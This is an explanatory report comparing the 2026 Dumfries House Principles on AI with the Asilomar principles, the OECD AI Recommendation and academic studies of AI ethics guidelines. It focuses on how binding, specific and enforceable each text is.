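# The Dumfries House Principles on AI: how they were received and how they compare with earlier AI principles

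## What was published in December 2026, and what non-binding principles are

The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence are ten non-binding principles for building and using AI. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions of international affairs, published them on 4 December 2026, and King Charles III marked the day with a reception at Buckingham Palace. The text grew out of a meeting in September, to which the King had invited leaders of AI companies at Dumfries House, a country house in Scotland. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon contributed to it, along with others from government, universities, civil society and philanthropy. The ten headlines, in the order in which they appear in Thesis9's *Are the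 King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), come to this in paraphrase:

1. AI is an essential driver of human progress.
2. Caution is common sense at the frontier, that is, in work on the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.
3. AI must serve people and the environment.
4. Power brings responsibility and should not escape accountability.
5. Human accountability must hold where the stakes are highest, so that an identifiable person answers for the decision.
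6. The principles cover the physical world as well as the digital one.
7. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
8. AI's benefits and burdens should fall fairly.
9. AI can and should open up more fulfilling work, of a kind that supports human dignity.
10. AI can and should improve education for young and disadvantaged people.

*King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the document is five pages long. Each headline is followed by a more specific passage on its "practical implications".

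Non-binding means that the principles create no legal duty and carry no penalty. According to Constantin (2026), in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, they are intended to let companies and governments measure their choices against the values and limits in the text when they face a new dilemma caused by AI. On the day of publication, LaCasse wrote in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it was still unclear whether the principles were binding. There is little doubt on the narrow legal point, because Ditchley is a charity and cannot make law, and its announcement said that the aim was "not to prescribe a regulatory system".

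### The two charities and the King

Ditchley takes its name from Ditchley Park, the English country house where it holds its discussions. Philanthropists, foundations and other organisations fund it, and its stated mission is to sustain peace, freedom and the rule of law. The foundation mainly works on relations between Britain, the United States and Europe, but it has also covered AI for about ten years. Before the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, for example, it held a preparatory discussion with the University of California, Berkeley, attended by Chinese participants and leading AI researchers. After the September meeting, it ran the confidential talks for the Dumfries House text, but it has no authority over any company that took part.

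The King's Foundation, a separate charity with its headquarters at Dumfries House and the King as its Royal Founding President, had a smaller role. D'Cruz (2026), in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*, describes the house as a regular venue for conferences on nature and sustainability. In that statement the foundation welcomes the principles and thanks the people who worked on them, but it does not claim any part in the drafting. The King's own interests may still have influenced the principles. According to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), Charles regards Dumfries House as a base for an idea he calls "harmony", a balance between modern society and the natural world, and he told the company leaders in September that it applied to AI. That would help explain why the environment appears alongside human beings in the third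 principle.

Britain is a constitutional monarchy, in which Parliament makes the law, elected ministers govern, and the monarch acts on their advice. The Victorian writer Walter Bagehot wrote that the monarch has only three rights in dealing with ministers: to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. A monarch can also invite people to a meeting, and few refuse. ABC News notes that Charles and Queen Camilla have used that power before to start conversations about global warming, domestic violence and adult literacy. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI said it works on technology companies in particular because of the glamour of a palace and because Britain is an early pioneer of AI that is not competing with the United States and China for the lead.

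The King had been using his right to warn about AI for some time. In a video message for the opening of the Bletchley Park summit, he praised AI as a great technological leap and urged countries to work together against its risks (Elston, 2023, *King warns of urgent need to 'combat significant risks of powerful AI'*). Huang Jensen, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told reporters from The Independent and other outlets that the King handed him a copy of that message at a later prize ceremony at St James's Palace and said, "I need to talk to you". Huang attended the Dumfries House meeting on 17 September 2026, and a photograph of the two walking to it ran with Scripps News' *The king and AI* (2026).

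None of this gives the King a say in policy. The monarch reads the King's Speech aloud at the opening of a session of Parliament, but ministers write every word of it. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, found bills on cybersecurity, health data, digital identity and facial recognition in the May 2026 speech, but no standalone bill on AI. Charles could not have added one. At the December reception he said that the principles place "obligations on all of us" (The Straits Times, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI*, 2026), but it is up to Parliament to make any of those obligations legally binding. The principles are not government policy either. Prime Minister Andy Burnham attended the reception, but he had set out a government policy four days earlier, when he told a parliamentary committee that he wanted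 to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to reach a global agreement on AI.

### Four kinds of text

Documents about how people should build AI differ considerably in how binding they are, but news reports tend to use words like "rules", "pledges" and "agreement" for them interchangeably. It helps to distinguish four kinds.

A statement of principles sets out what its authors think is right, and anyone can write one. An early example for AI is the 23 Asilomar principles, which a gathering of AI researchers and others produced in 2017. The California legislature later took up a resolution that quotes them. In the copy on LegiScan, a database of American legislation, the first principle is that research should aim to create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". A researcher can agree with that entirely without changing how they work.

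A voluntary commitment is a specific public promise by a company to do something that no law requires. An outsider can, at least in principle, find out later whether the company kept it. In September 2026 the White House and major AI developers agreed on a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, and in December President Trump's AI task force set deadlines for four parts of it. LaCasse reports that developers are to have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent committees to review compliance by 31 January 2027. LaCasse calls these deadlines binding, but this is a loose use of the word, since LaCasse also reports that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed them.

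Governments can issue a joint declaration, such as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). According to Digital Watch's *The Bletchley declaration on AI safety*, 28 nations backed it. In the declaration, the governments "note" the potential for unforeseen risks and "affirm" that dealing with them is necessary and urgent. They describe a shared view of a problem, and no parliament had to ratify the text. An intergovernmental recommendation is similar, but an international organisation, such as the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, adopts it for its member governments. Neither kind of text has legal force, though a government that ignores one risks some embarrassment.

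A binding law differs from non-binding principles because an authority can punish those who break it, and because it applies to people who never agreed to it, including any company that wants to do business where the law is in force. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, which the EU was still passing at the time of the Bletchley summit, according to ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*. It became law in 2024, and companies that violate it face fines.

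These kinds of text can appear at the same time and don't have to follow a set order. According to ITPro, on 30 October 2023, around the time of the summit, the G7 group of large economies agreed a set of guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers, and President Biden signed an executive order that required AI firms to report risks. Only the order had legal force, but it did not last as long as the G7 texts. A president can cancel a predecessor's executive orders, and Donald Trump cancelled this one in January 2025.

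The Dumfries House Principles are a statement of principles, like the Asilomar list. They are not voluntary commitments, because those require a company to promise a particular act in its own name, and Ditchley announced no such promise. They could be mistaken for commitments because so many companies were present and LaCasse writes of "commitments by developers" in the text.

### Participants and signatories

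Ditchley's announcement refers to "participants" from the companies. A participant helped draft a text or attended a meeting about it, whereas a signatory formally puts its name to the text. Faisal reports that the document has no list of signatories. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories, and the writers at Thesis9 say the companies put "their names to" the values. Ditchley's own wording is the better evidence, because a foundation that had secured the signatures of the world's leading AI companies would have had good reason to advertise them.

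The distinction between signing and participating matters to anyone who later wants to hold a company to the principles. If a company has signed a text, a critic can quote any line of it and ask why the company acted otherwise, but a company that only participated may have argued against that line and lost. At the reception, the King spoke of "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement". Because the talks were confidential, outsiders cannot tell who disagreed with what. An executive can also sit in a drafting session without committing their company to anything.

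Some companies did more than take part. In Ditchley's announcement, George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with national governments, says "We welcome the Dumfries House Principles for AI". This is public approval on OpenAI's behalf, and it will be awkward for the company to disown, but it isn't a promise to follow the text. There was little doubt about whether participants endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Its full title mentions only countries "attending" the summit, but those countries issued the declaration in their own name.

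### Five questions for comparing texts

A 2017 list by researchers and a declaration by 28 governments are hard to compare directly, so this report uses the same five questions for each text: who wrote it, who endorsed it, what it calls for, how specific those requests are, and who checks whether they are met.

Authorship matters most when the writers are also the people whose conduct the principles cover. The staff of AI companies know better than anyone what their systems can do, but they also have an obvious interest in rules they already meet. Thesis9 describes the Dumfries House text as close to "a code of values that companies have helped draft themselves". That is fair, though people from government, universities and charities also took part in the talks, and Ditchley drafted the text.

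How much an endorsement list matters depends on who signed as well as how many did. A long list can mean that the principles were weakened to get signatures, since drafters who need the consent of several rival companies, or of governments with little else in common, have a reason to drop whatever any one of them would refuse.

In their original wording, none of the ten headlines in the Dumfries House Principles names a company, a government or an official as the one who has to act. The subjects of the sentences are AI, prudence, power, accountability, the benefits of AI and the principles themselves. The first two headlines are statements of what AI is and what common sense is rather than requests, and the sixth sets the scope of the rest. Two headlines use "must", one on serving people and the environment and the other on human accountability. Elsewhere the Principles use "should".

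A principle is specific, roughly speaking, if two honest people looking at the same company would agree on whether it had complied. They could argue for years over "safe, honest, and transparent by design". The practical implications are more specific. Under the accountability principle, Thesis9 reports, anyone affected by one of the "most consequential decisions" in fields such as health, justice, education or security should be able to appeal to a person if AI played a part in it. A patient or defendant could find out whether such an appeal exists, though people could still disagree about which decisions are "most consequential". A deadline of 31 January 2027 leaves almost no room for disagreement.

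Courts, regulators, outside auditors, internal company committees and journalists can all check whether companies keep their commitments, but they differ in how much they can see and what they can do about what they find. Under the American commitments of September 2026, a task force sets dates and committees are to review compliance, but there is no penalty for non-compliance. Thesis9 points out that no body is responsible for checking whether companies live up to the Dumfries House Principles.

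## 2017: the Asilomar principles, written by researchers

Nearly ten years before the Dumfries House meeting, a conference in California produced one of the first widely signed lists of AI principles. The conference was called Beneficial AI, and its host was the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that dates from 2014 and tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. According to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, more than 100 people met from 5 to 8 January 2017 at the Asilomar Conference Grounds. Biologists had met at the same place in 1975 to agree on precautions for experiments with recombinant DNA. The AI researchers and their guests left with 23 principles. (Another meeting there in April 2026 led to *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (2026), which is a separate text.)

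### How the conference chose its principles

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the institute's staff compiled a long list of views on managing AI from other people's reports, then looked for overlaps to reduce it to a set of candidate principles. Before the conference, they surveyed the attendees and heavily revised the list in response to the improvements and additions they suggested.

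At Asilomar, small groups reviewed the candidate principles. They improved existing principles, wrote several new ones, and sometimes produced competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then polled all the attendees on every version. Each of the 23 principles on the final list had the support of at least 90% of the participants.

Under this rule, a dozen or so of the little over 100 people in the room could block a principle by withholding their support, so anyone who wanted to save a contentious one had good reason to soften its wording. But the institute published the rule, so outsiders know how much agreement lay behind each Asilomar principle, whereas the confidential talks on the Dumfries House text left no such record.

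The Future of Life Institute describes its conferences as invite-only, and it has said that the principles came from AI researchers, economists, legal scholars, ethicists and philosophers. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre that studies threats to human survival, reported that its three co-founders, Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price, all gave talks or sat on panels, and that colleagues from sister institutes in Cambridge and Oxford also attended (CSER, 2017). People who already took extreme risks from AI seriously were therefore well represented. Only invitees could vote on the principles, although several principles concern what is good for all of humanity.

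### What the principles call for

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) groups its principles into research issues (five), ethics and values (thirteen), and longer-term issues (five).

The principles on research cover the purpose of AI research, funding for work on keeping AI beneficial, contact between researchers and policymakers, and a culture of cooperation and trust. The last one, "Race Avoidance", is that teams developing AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". The heading is stronger than the principle itself, because two companies could race each other and still comply, provided they worked together to keep either from cutting corners on safety.

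Most of the principles in the ethics group apply to AI of any period, such as the principles that systems should be safe throughout their working life, that people should control the data they generate, and that AI should benefit as many people as possible. One of the more specific principles is that an autonomous system involved in a judicial decision should provide an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. A defence lawyer could find out fairly quickly whether a court met that standard.

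Under the principle on human control, humans should choose "how and whether" to delegate decisions to AI systems, in pursuit of goals that humans have chosen. The principle doesn't rule out delegating any particular decision. A government that deliberately let software decide who receives welfare payments would satisfy it, because people made that choice.

Under the principle on weapons, states should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and kill people without a human decision, but the weapons themselves are not banned. Toby Walsh, an AI professor who signed the list, said the race was already under way and that the "stupid AI" in such weapons would be unable to tell soldiers from civilians. The Future of Life Institute went further in June 2018 with its Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge. Signatories, of whom the institute counts 5,218, agreed that nobody should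 ever leave the decision to kill a person to a machine. The pledge sets a red line, meaning a use of AI to be ruled out altogether, and the Asilomar list has nothing so definite. In September 2026, ministers and UN officials at a forum co-sponsored by the institute were still calling for negotiations on a binding treaty to begin.

The five longer-term principles made the list unusual for its time. They are about AI far more capable than anything that existed in 2017:

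- **Capability caution.** Since there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of what AI will be able to do.
- **Importance.** Advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth, and deserves care and resources to match.
- **Risks.** Planning and efforts to reduce the risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", must be in proportion to their expected impact. An existential risk is one of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future.
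- **Recursive self-improvement.** Strict safety and control measures must apply to AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could make them rapidly better or more numerous.
- **Common good.** Developers should build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals and for all humanity "rather than one state or organization".

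Only three of the 23 Asilomar principles use the word "must". Two cover risks and recursive self-improvement, and the third protects people's liberty when AI processes their data. The principles therefore use their firmest language mostly for the most distant dangers. Even there, they don't specify what the strict measures would be or who would impose them.

### Doubts among the signatories

Some signatories had reservations about the list, and the institute published some of these reservations in January 2017 with its account of how the list was written. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle of capability caution as a scientist, since scientists shouldn't make unjustified assumptions. But the principle bothered Weld because it seemed to hint that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, which Weld thought distracted from closer and probably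 bigger problems, such as job loss or terrorists who use AI to kill. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, by contrast, concluded from the same sentence that AI safety researchers should assume AI will become as capable as it possibly can, and prepare for that.

The sentence is vague enough that two experts who disagreed about whether superhuman AI deserved much attention could both support it, which is presumably part of how it could clear a 90% threshold. Other signatories found particular principles too narrow. Francesca Rossi, then on leave from the University of Padova at IBM, pointed out that the principle on aligning AI with human values covers only "highly autonomous" systems, although alignment matters just as much for systems that work closely with a person who makes the final decision. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a law professor, expected AI to bring profound change well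 before anyone would call it advanced.

Weld's objection is weaker now in one respect. In September 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at Dumfries House that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, was a few years away, as Stan (2026) reported in *We will not lose control of our destiny*. This does not refute the point about priorities, since someone can expect superhuman AI soon and still think that job loss deserves more attention than it gets.

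### Who signed, and who reappears in 2026

The institute put the principles online as an open letter that anyone could sign. It has collected 5,720 signatures, 1,797 from AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 from other people. The great majority of the signatories had therefore not been at the conference, but they all signed a fixed text, which nobody has done for the Dumfries House Principles.

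The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists eleven of the best-known signatories, among them Elon Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. It also mentions endorsements from "AI research leaders" at Google DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI. These leaders endorsed the principles as individuals and did not commit their employers to them.

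Two of the eleven reappear in the history of the Dumfries House principles. One is Hassabis, who attended the September meeting and in December called the new principles an "important initiative". According to ABC News, Hassabis also said that research on safety and security needs "an order of magnitude more resources and talent". The Asilomar list that Hassabis had signed nine years earlier already included a principle on funding such research, so the remark implies that little had come of it, even if Hassabis didn't intend that.

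The other is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who now heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Thesis9, citing the BBC, reports that Russell welcomed the Dumfries House Principles but said that companies cannot keep acting as though they alone decide what happens.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is not among the eleven. He may still have signed, since thousands of people did, but there isn't enough evidence to count him as a link between the two texts. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, represented the company at Dumfries House in September 2026, and George Osborne gave its statement that December.

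### California's endorsement

The clearest official success of the Asilomar principles was their endorsement by the legislature of California, the state where they were written. Kevin Kiley, a member of the State Assembly, led the effort and introduced the resolution with colleagues in April 2018. Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018) lists 73 sponsors. The Assembly passed the resolution in June, and the Senate passed it on 30 August.

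The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) is a concurrent resolution, by which the two chambers express a shared opinion without making law. It expresses support for the principles "as guiding values" for the development of AI and for related public policy. The institute overstated its legal force by announcing that the state had "unanimously adopted legislation", but conceded in the same announcement that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

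Kiley argued for the resolution by saying that endorsing the principles would help reinforce "California's competitive edge" in AI while making sure that many people shared the benefits. The principles include race avoidance, yet Kiley presented them as a way for California to stay ahead of other states.

Legislators tried to repeat the endorsement five years later. In August 2023 the Assembly adopted a near-identical resolution by 74 votes to none, but the last step listed in Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023) is the resolution's referral to the Senate's judiciary committee on 23 August. By then the subject had become more urgent. An analysis written for a California State Assembly committee cites a one-sentence statement that OpenAI's leader, Altman, and the leaders of Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed that year: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

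### What became of the principle against racing

The Future of Life Institute continued to treat the race to develop AI as an unsolved problem. When California endorsed the principles, Jessica Cussins, who led the institute's work on AI policy, said that AI needed new norms to "counteract dangerous race dynamics". The institute also ran a series of follow-up articles on the principles, including one titled "Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?"

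By September 2026 AI companies openly disagreed about whether to slow down. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned with a grave warning about AI's risks, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded with an essay saying that the industry might have to slow down. Amodei proposed that companies and countries work out a coordinated plan for doing so, the Associated Press reported on 17 September. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who opposed the call to slow down, told the Dumfries House meeting that it was up to each company to develop its technology safely and hold back any product that was not yet safe.

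Huang's position is reasonable, and a company that followed it would not be cutting corners. But the Asilomar principle went further and called for active cooperation, with good reason. A company that holds back a product on its own may lose customers and investors to a rival that doesn't, and fear of this tempts companies to cut corners. Amodei's proposal is much closer to what the conference agreed in 2017. Amodei, the head of a leading company, still had to propose it in 2026, which suggests that the cooperation had mostly not happened.

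There are still some signs of cooperation. The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities of September 2026 is a common set of obligations for competing companies. But nobody can say exactly how far the industry has met or broken the 2017 principle, because it doesn't specify which safety standards it covers.

The principle on recursive self-improvement has become relevant sooner than many of its supporters would have expected. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Burnham read a parliamentary committee part of a letter from the AI Security Institute, the British government's research body on AI risks. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published by the MP Liam Byrne (2026), the institute wrote that AI companies "are now using AI to build their next models" and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. The institute called it highly uncertain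 whether AI could eventually build better AI without any human involvement.

The 2017 text doesn't make clear whether this triggers its "strict safety and control measures", and no one has the authority to interpret it. The principle covers systems "designed to recursively self-improve". A company whose engineers use a general-purpose model to write code for the next one could argue that it hasn't designed such a system, and a critic could reply that the effect is the same.

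### From principles to calls for a halt

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It has gathered 31,810 signatures, more than five times as many as the Asilomar principles. The letter quotes the Asilomar principle on the importance of advanced AI and says that nobody was planning for the technology with the care that principle calls for.

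The letter was far more specific than any of the 23 principles. It specified who should act, what they should stop doing and for how long, so anyone could see six months later whether they had complied. No major developer paused. Musk, who had signed both the Asilomar principles and the letter, launched a new AI company, xAI, that same year.

The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which has more than 106,000 signatories by the institute's count, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition has no end date and would last until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support. The conditions in the 2017 principle on the common good concerned the purpose of superintelligence and whom it should benefit. A company could claim to meet those by declaring good intentions,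 but it could not declare a scientific consensus or public support by itself.

In a statement the Future of Life Institute published on 27 February 2026, its president, Max Tegmark, also called on lawmakers to write red lines for AI into law. He was responding to an ultimatum from the US Department of War, and said that people should not have to depend on a company's internal policy for their safety and basic rights.

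## 2019 to 2021: the OECD principles and the first studies of AI principles

In May 2019, a little over two years after the Asilomar conference, governments agreed on their own AI principles through the OECD. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first standard on AI that governments had adopted together. Companies, ministries, universities and charities had published dozens of similar lists of principles since 2016, and researchers were starting to count them and to doubt that they did much good.

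### How the OECD text came about

The OECD's council can adopt Decisions, which bind every member country except those that abstain, and Recommendations, which are not binding. The OECD describes a Recommendation as "a political commitment" that governments are expected to do their best to implement. Countries outside the organisation can also join a Recommendation, and the OECD calls every government that has accepted one an adherent. Adherence is weaker than ratifying a treaty but much firmer than taking part in a confidential drafting session, because the government publicly accepts a fixed text.

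The OECD's committee on digital policy agreed to form an expert group in May 2018. More than 50 people joined it, from governments, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities, and they met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's final document into a draft recommendation and approved it in mid-March, and ministers adopted it on 22 May. The OECD's council makes recommendations by mutual agreement, so a single member could have blocked the text by voting against it, whereas blocking a principle at Asilomar took about a dozen people. Each member's power to block the text helps explain why much of the wording is so general.

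All 36 countries that were then OECD members signed up to the principles, as did Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In June 2019 the leaders of the G20 "welcomed" a set of AI principles drawn from the Recommendation. "Welcomed" is a mild word, but the G20 includes China, India and Russia, which are not OECD members.

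### What it calls for

The first half of the Recommendation contains five principles for "AI actors", the organisations and individuals with an active role in an AI system's life, from planning to retirement. A bank that uses someone else's software to assess loans is an AI actor, and so is the company that built the software. In paraphrase, the current versions of the principles are:

1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: people should pursue AI that benefits people and the planet, for example by reducing inequality.
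2. The rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy: AI actors should respect these throughout, with safeguards such as human oversight.
3. Transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those it harms should have enough information to challenge its output.
4. Robustness, security and safety: systems should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, without unreasonable risks.
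5. Accountability: AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of their systems, make decisions traceable and manage risks at every stage.

The second half recommends that governments invest in AI research, support the data and computing infrastructure that AI needs, and let developers test systems in controlled settings. It also recommends that they prepare workers for change through training and social protection, and cooperate internationally on technical standards and ways to measure progress.

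The transparency principle is the most specific of the five for AI actors. If a bank refused someone a loan, that person could check whether the bank had told them that AI was involved. But the bank is expected to explain the factors behind the refusal in plain terms only "where feasible and useful", and nobody outside the bank is responsible for deciding when that is. The other principles contain similar qualifications, such as "appropriate to the context" and "consistent with the state of the art".

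The Recommendation also has an economic purpose that the Asilomar list mostly lacked. Its preamble describes trustworthiness as a potential "competitive parameter in the global marketplace". The Recommendation has no counterpart to the Asilomar principles on superintelligence and existential risk.

### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

The OECD has revised the text twice. On 8 November 2023 it changed only the definition of an AI system, which determines what the rest of the Recommendation applies to. Under the 2019 definition, an AI system made predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". This didn't describe chatbots well, because they produce essays and pictures and learn much of their behaviour from training data without anyone writing it down as a goal.

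The new definition covers any machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce outputs that can affect the physical or virtual world, whether its objectives are "explicit or implicit". The outputs now include "content" as well as predictions, recommendations and decisions. Input can come from machines as well as people, and systems can continue to change after release.

The revision of 3 May 2024 was broader. Its most concrete addition is that there should be mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. An inspector could ask a company to demonstrate such a mechanism, though the company could cite the words "as appropriate" to argue that it doesn't need one.

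Two additions concern false information. AI actors should address misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, and mechanisms should strengthen "information integrity" where this is technically feasible. Both additions require respect for freedom of expression, but the Recommendation doesn't explain what to do when this conflicts with addressing false information.

The OECD also announced an explicit reference to environmental sustainability, which it said had become considerably more important since 2019. The original principle already mentioned the planet, sustainable development and protecting natural environments, and the OECD only added the words "environmental sustainability" to the end of the same sentence. It did not add any target for the energy or water that AI systems use.

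Other edits added references to intentional and unintentional misuse of AI and clarified what AI actors should disclose. The OECD also expanded the passages on traceability and risk management and moved them to the accountability principle. That principle now lists the risks to manage, including harmful bias and threats to labour and intellectual property rights. This detail makes it more useful to an auditor than a bare statement that companies should be accountable.

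### Who has joined, and what governments did with the text

The OECD's overview page lists 47 adherents, which is probably out of date. Digital Watch's *OECD updates its AI Principles* gave the same number, including the European Union, for the May 2024 revision, and Saudi Arabia has joined since then. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) counted it among ten adherents from outside the OECD. With the OECD's 38 current members, that makes 48 countries, or 49 adherents with the EU.

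Non-binding principles can have legal effects if lawmakers borrow from them. In a report to its ministers on the principles' first five years, the OECD (2024) noted that both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights had adopted its updated definition of an AI system. Both are binding, and the definition helps determine whom they cover. The OECD also found that Britain's and Israel's principles for AI reflect its own, and that Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye drew on them for national strategies. The borrowing is even clearer in Brazil's strategy, whose headings, as listed in the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Examples of international principles*, are almost word for word the OECD's original five.

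The definition is the least moral part of the Recommendation, and a legislature can copy it without accepting any of the principles. Still, it gives companies that work in several countries a common way to decide whether a product counts as AI. Anyone can check the definition's influence by comparing the texts, without relying on the OECD's own account.

The evidence from the OECD's tracking of national policies is weaker. Twice a year, the OECD invites officials in about 70 jurisdictions to report their AI policies for a public database. By January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives, 850 of them from the adherents and the EU. By then 41 adherents had a national AI strategy, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017. The OECD regards this as a sign of commitment to its principles, but governments had many other reasons to write AI strategies in those years, and investment in research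 was among their main priorities. The data are also self-reported, and the OECD acknowledged that mechanisms for monitoring and evaluating the strategies were still rare.

In February 2026 the OECD (2026) launched an index that measures national AI capabilities and progress in implementing the Recommendation. The index focuses on the OECD's five recommendations to governments, so a country could score well even if companies based there ignored the five principles for AI actors. The OECD's next full report on implementation is due by May 2029.

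### Did the principles agree with each other?

By 2019 there were enough lists of AI principles for researchers to study them as a group. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents, 88% of them released after 2016. The sample includes the Asilomar principles but not the OECD's. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), the study included only documents that an institution had issued in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, and that referred explicitly to AI and expressed a moral preference for a course of action.

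The researchers coded the documents by hand and found eleven broad principles, none of which appeared in all 84. Five appeared in more than half, but the documents often meant different things by them:

| Principle | Documents, of 84 | Where the documents differed |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | What to disclose: source code, use of data, limitations, possible impact |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Whether to focus on removing bias, on diversity, or on a right to appeal and redress |
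| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | Whether harm mainly meant discrimination, loss of privacy or bodily injury |
| Responsibility | 60 | Who should answer: developers, designers, institutions or the industry |
| Privacy | 47 | Whether to rely on technical protections, more research and awareness, or regulation |

Some of these differences matched the interests of whoever wrote the document. Data protection offices and nonprofits were the main advocates of audits as a way to make AI transparent, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. Companies also wrote much less about discrimination than about fairness and bias, although discrimination is the easiest of the three to sue over. The documents differed on whether only humans could be accountable or AI systems could be too.

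The principles can also conflict. Jobin and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias, while the people in those datasets want more control over their information. A document that endorses both fairness and privacy doesn't help that developer unless it explains which should take priority.

The six less common principles were beneficence, or doing good (41 documents), freedom and autonomy (34), trust (28), sustainability (14), dignity (13) and solidarity (6). Only a minority of the documents covered the environment in 2019, so its place in the third Dumfries House principle is less routine than it may look. References to solidarity were mostly about the labour market, such as calls for a strong safety net for people who lose work to AI.

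Jobin and colleagues describe the overlap as an emerging "global convergence", but their sample was not very global. The United States and Britain produced 34 of the 84 documents, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own. No document came from a Chinese issuer either, perhaps partly because of the study's choice of languages. Counting documents also overstates how many independent organisations agreed, because some appear more than once. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, has three documents, and IBM, Intel and Microsoft have two each. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, partly filled the geographic gap in November 2021, when its member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI with many of the same headings.

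In *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center analysed a smaller sample of 36 prominent documents, including the Asilomar and OECD lists, and sorted their contents into eight themes. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in all 36, privacy and accountability each in 97%, and human control of technology in only 69%. The more recent documents tended to cover all eight themes, which suggests the lists were becoming more alike.

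Privacy appeared in 97% of the documents in the Harvard study and 56% of those in the larger one. The most likely reason for the gap is the choice of documents. Prominent, general lists tend to cover everything, whereas the larger sample also included narrower texts, on radiology or automated driving for example. Such percentages therefore depend heavily on how the sample is chosen. The recurrence of the same few words is a more reliable finding, as is the lack of agreement on what they required.

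### Mittelstadt's argument

Mittelstadt (2019), of the Oxford Internet Institute, argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that agreement on these words might achieve very little. Many of the lists closely resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics, which are respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Those principles have had a real influence on medicine, but Mittelstadt attributed their success to conditions that AI development lacks.

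One of these is a shared aim. Doctors have a fiduciary duty to put their patients' interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and companies owe their main duty to shareholders. Mittelstadt considers the objection that hospitals also have budgets to meet and that private firms develop many new drugs. Mittelstadt replies that strict regulation stops those firms from sacrificing patients to profit, and that AI had no comparable rules in 2019.

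Medicine also has a long professional history, and much of its guidance was written in response to disasters. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners. In the United States, the National Research Act of 1974 and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no such shared history. They have to work out for themselves what words like "fairness" and "dignity" require, and reasonable people can disagree about that because of their politics or philosophy. Mittelstadt worries that agreement on the words hides this disagreement until someone has to build a system.

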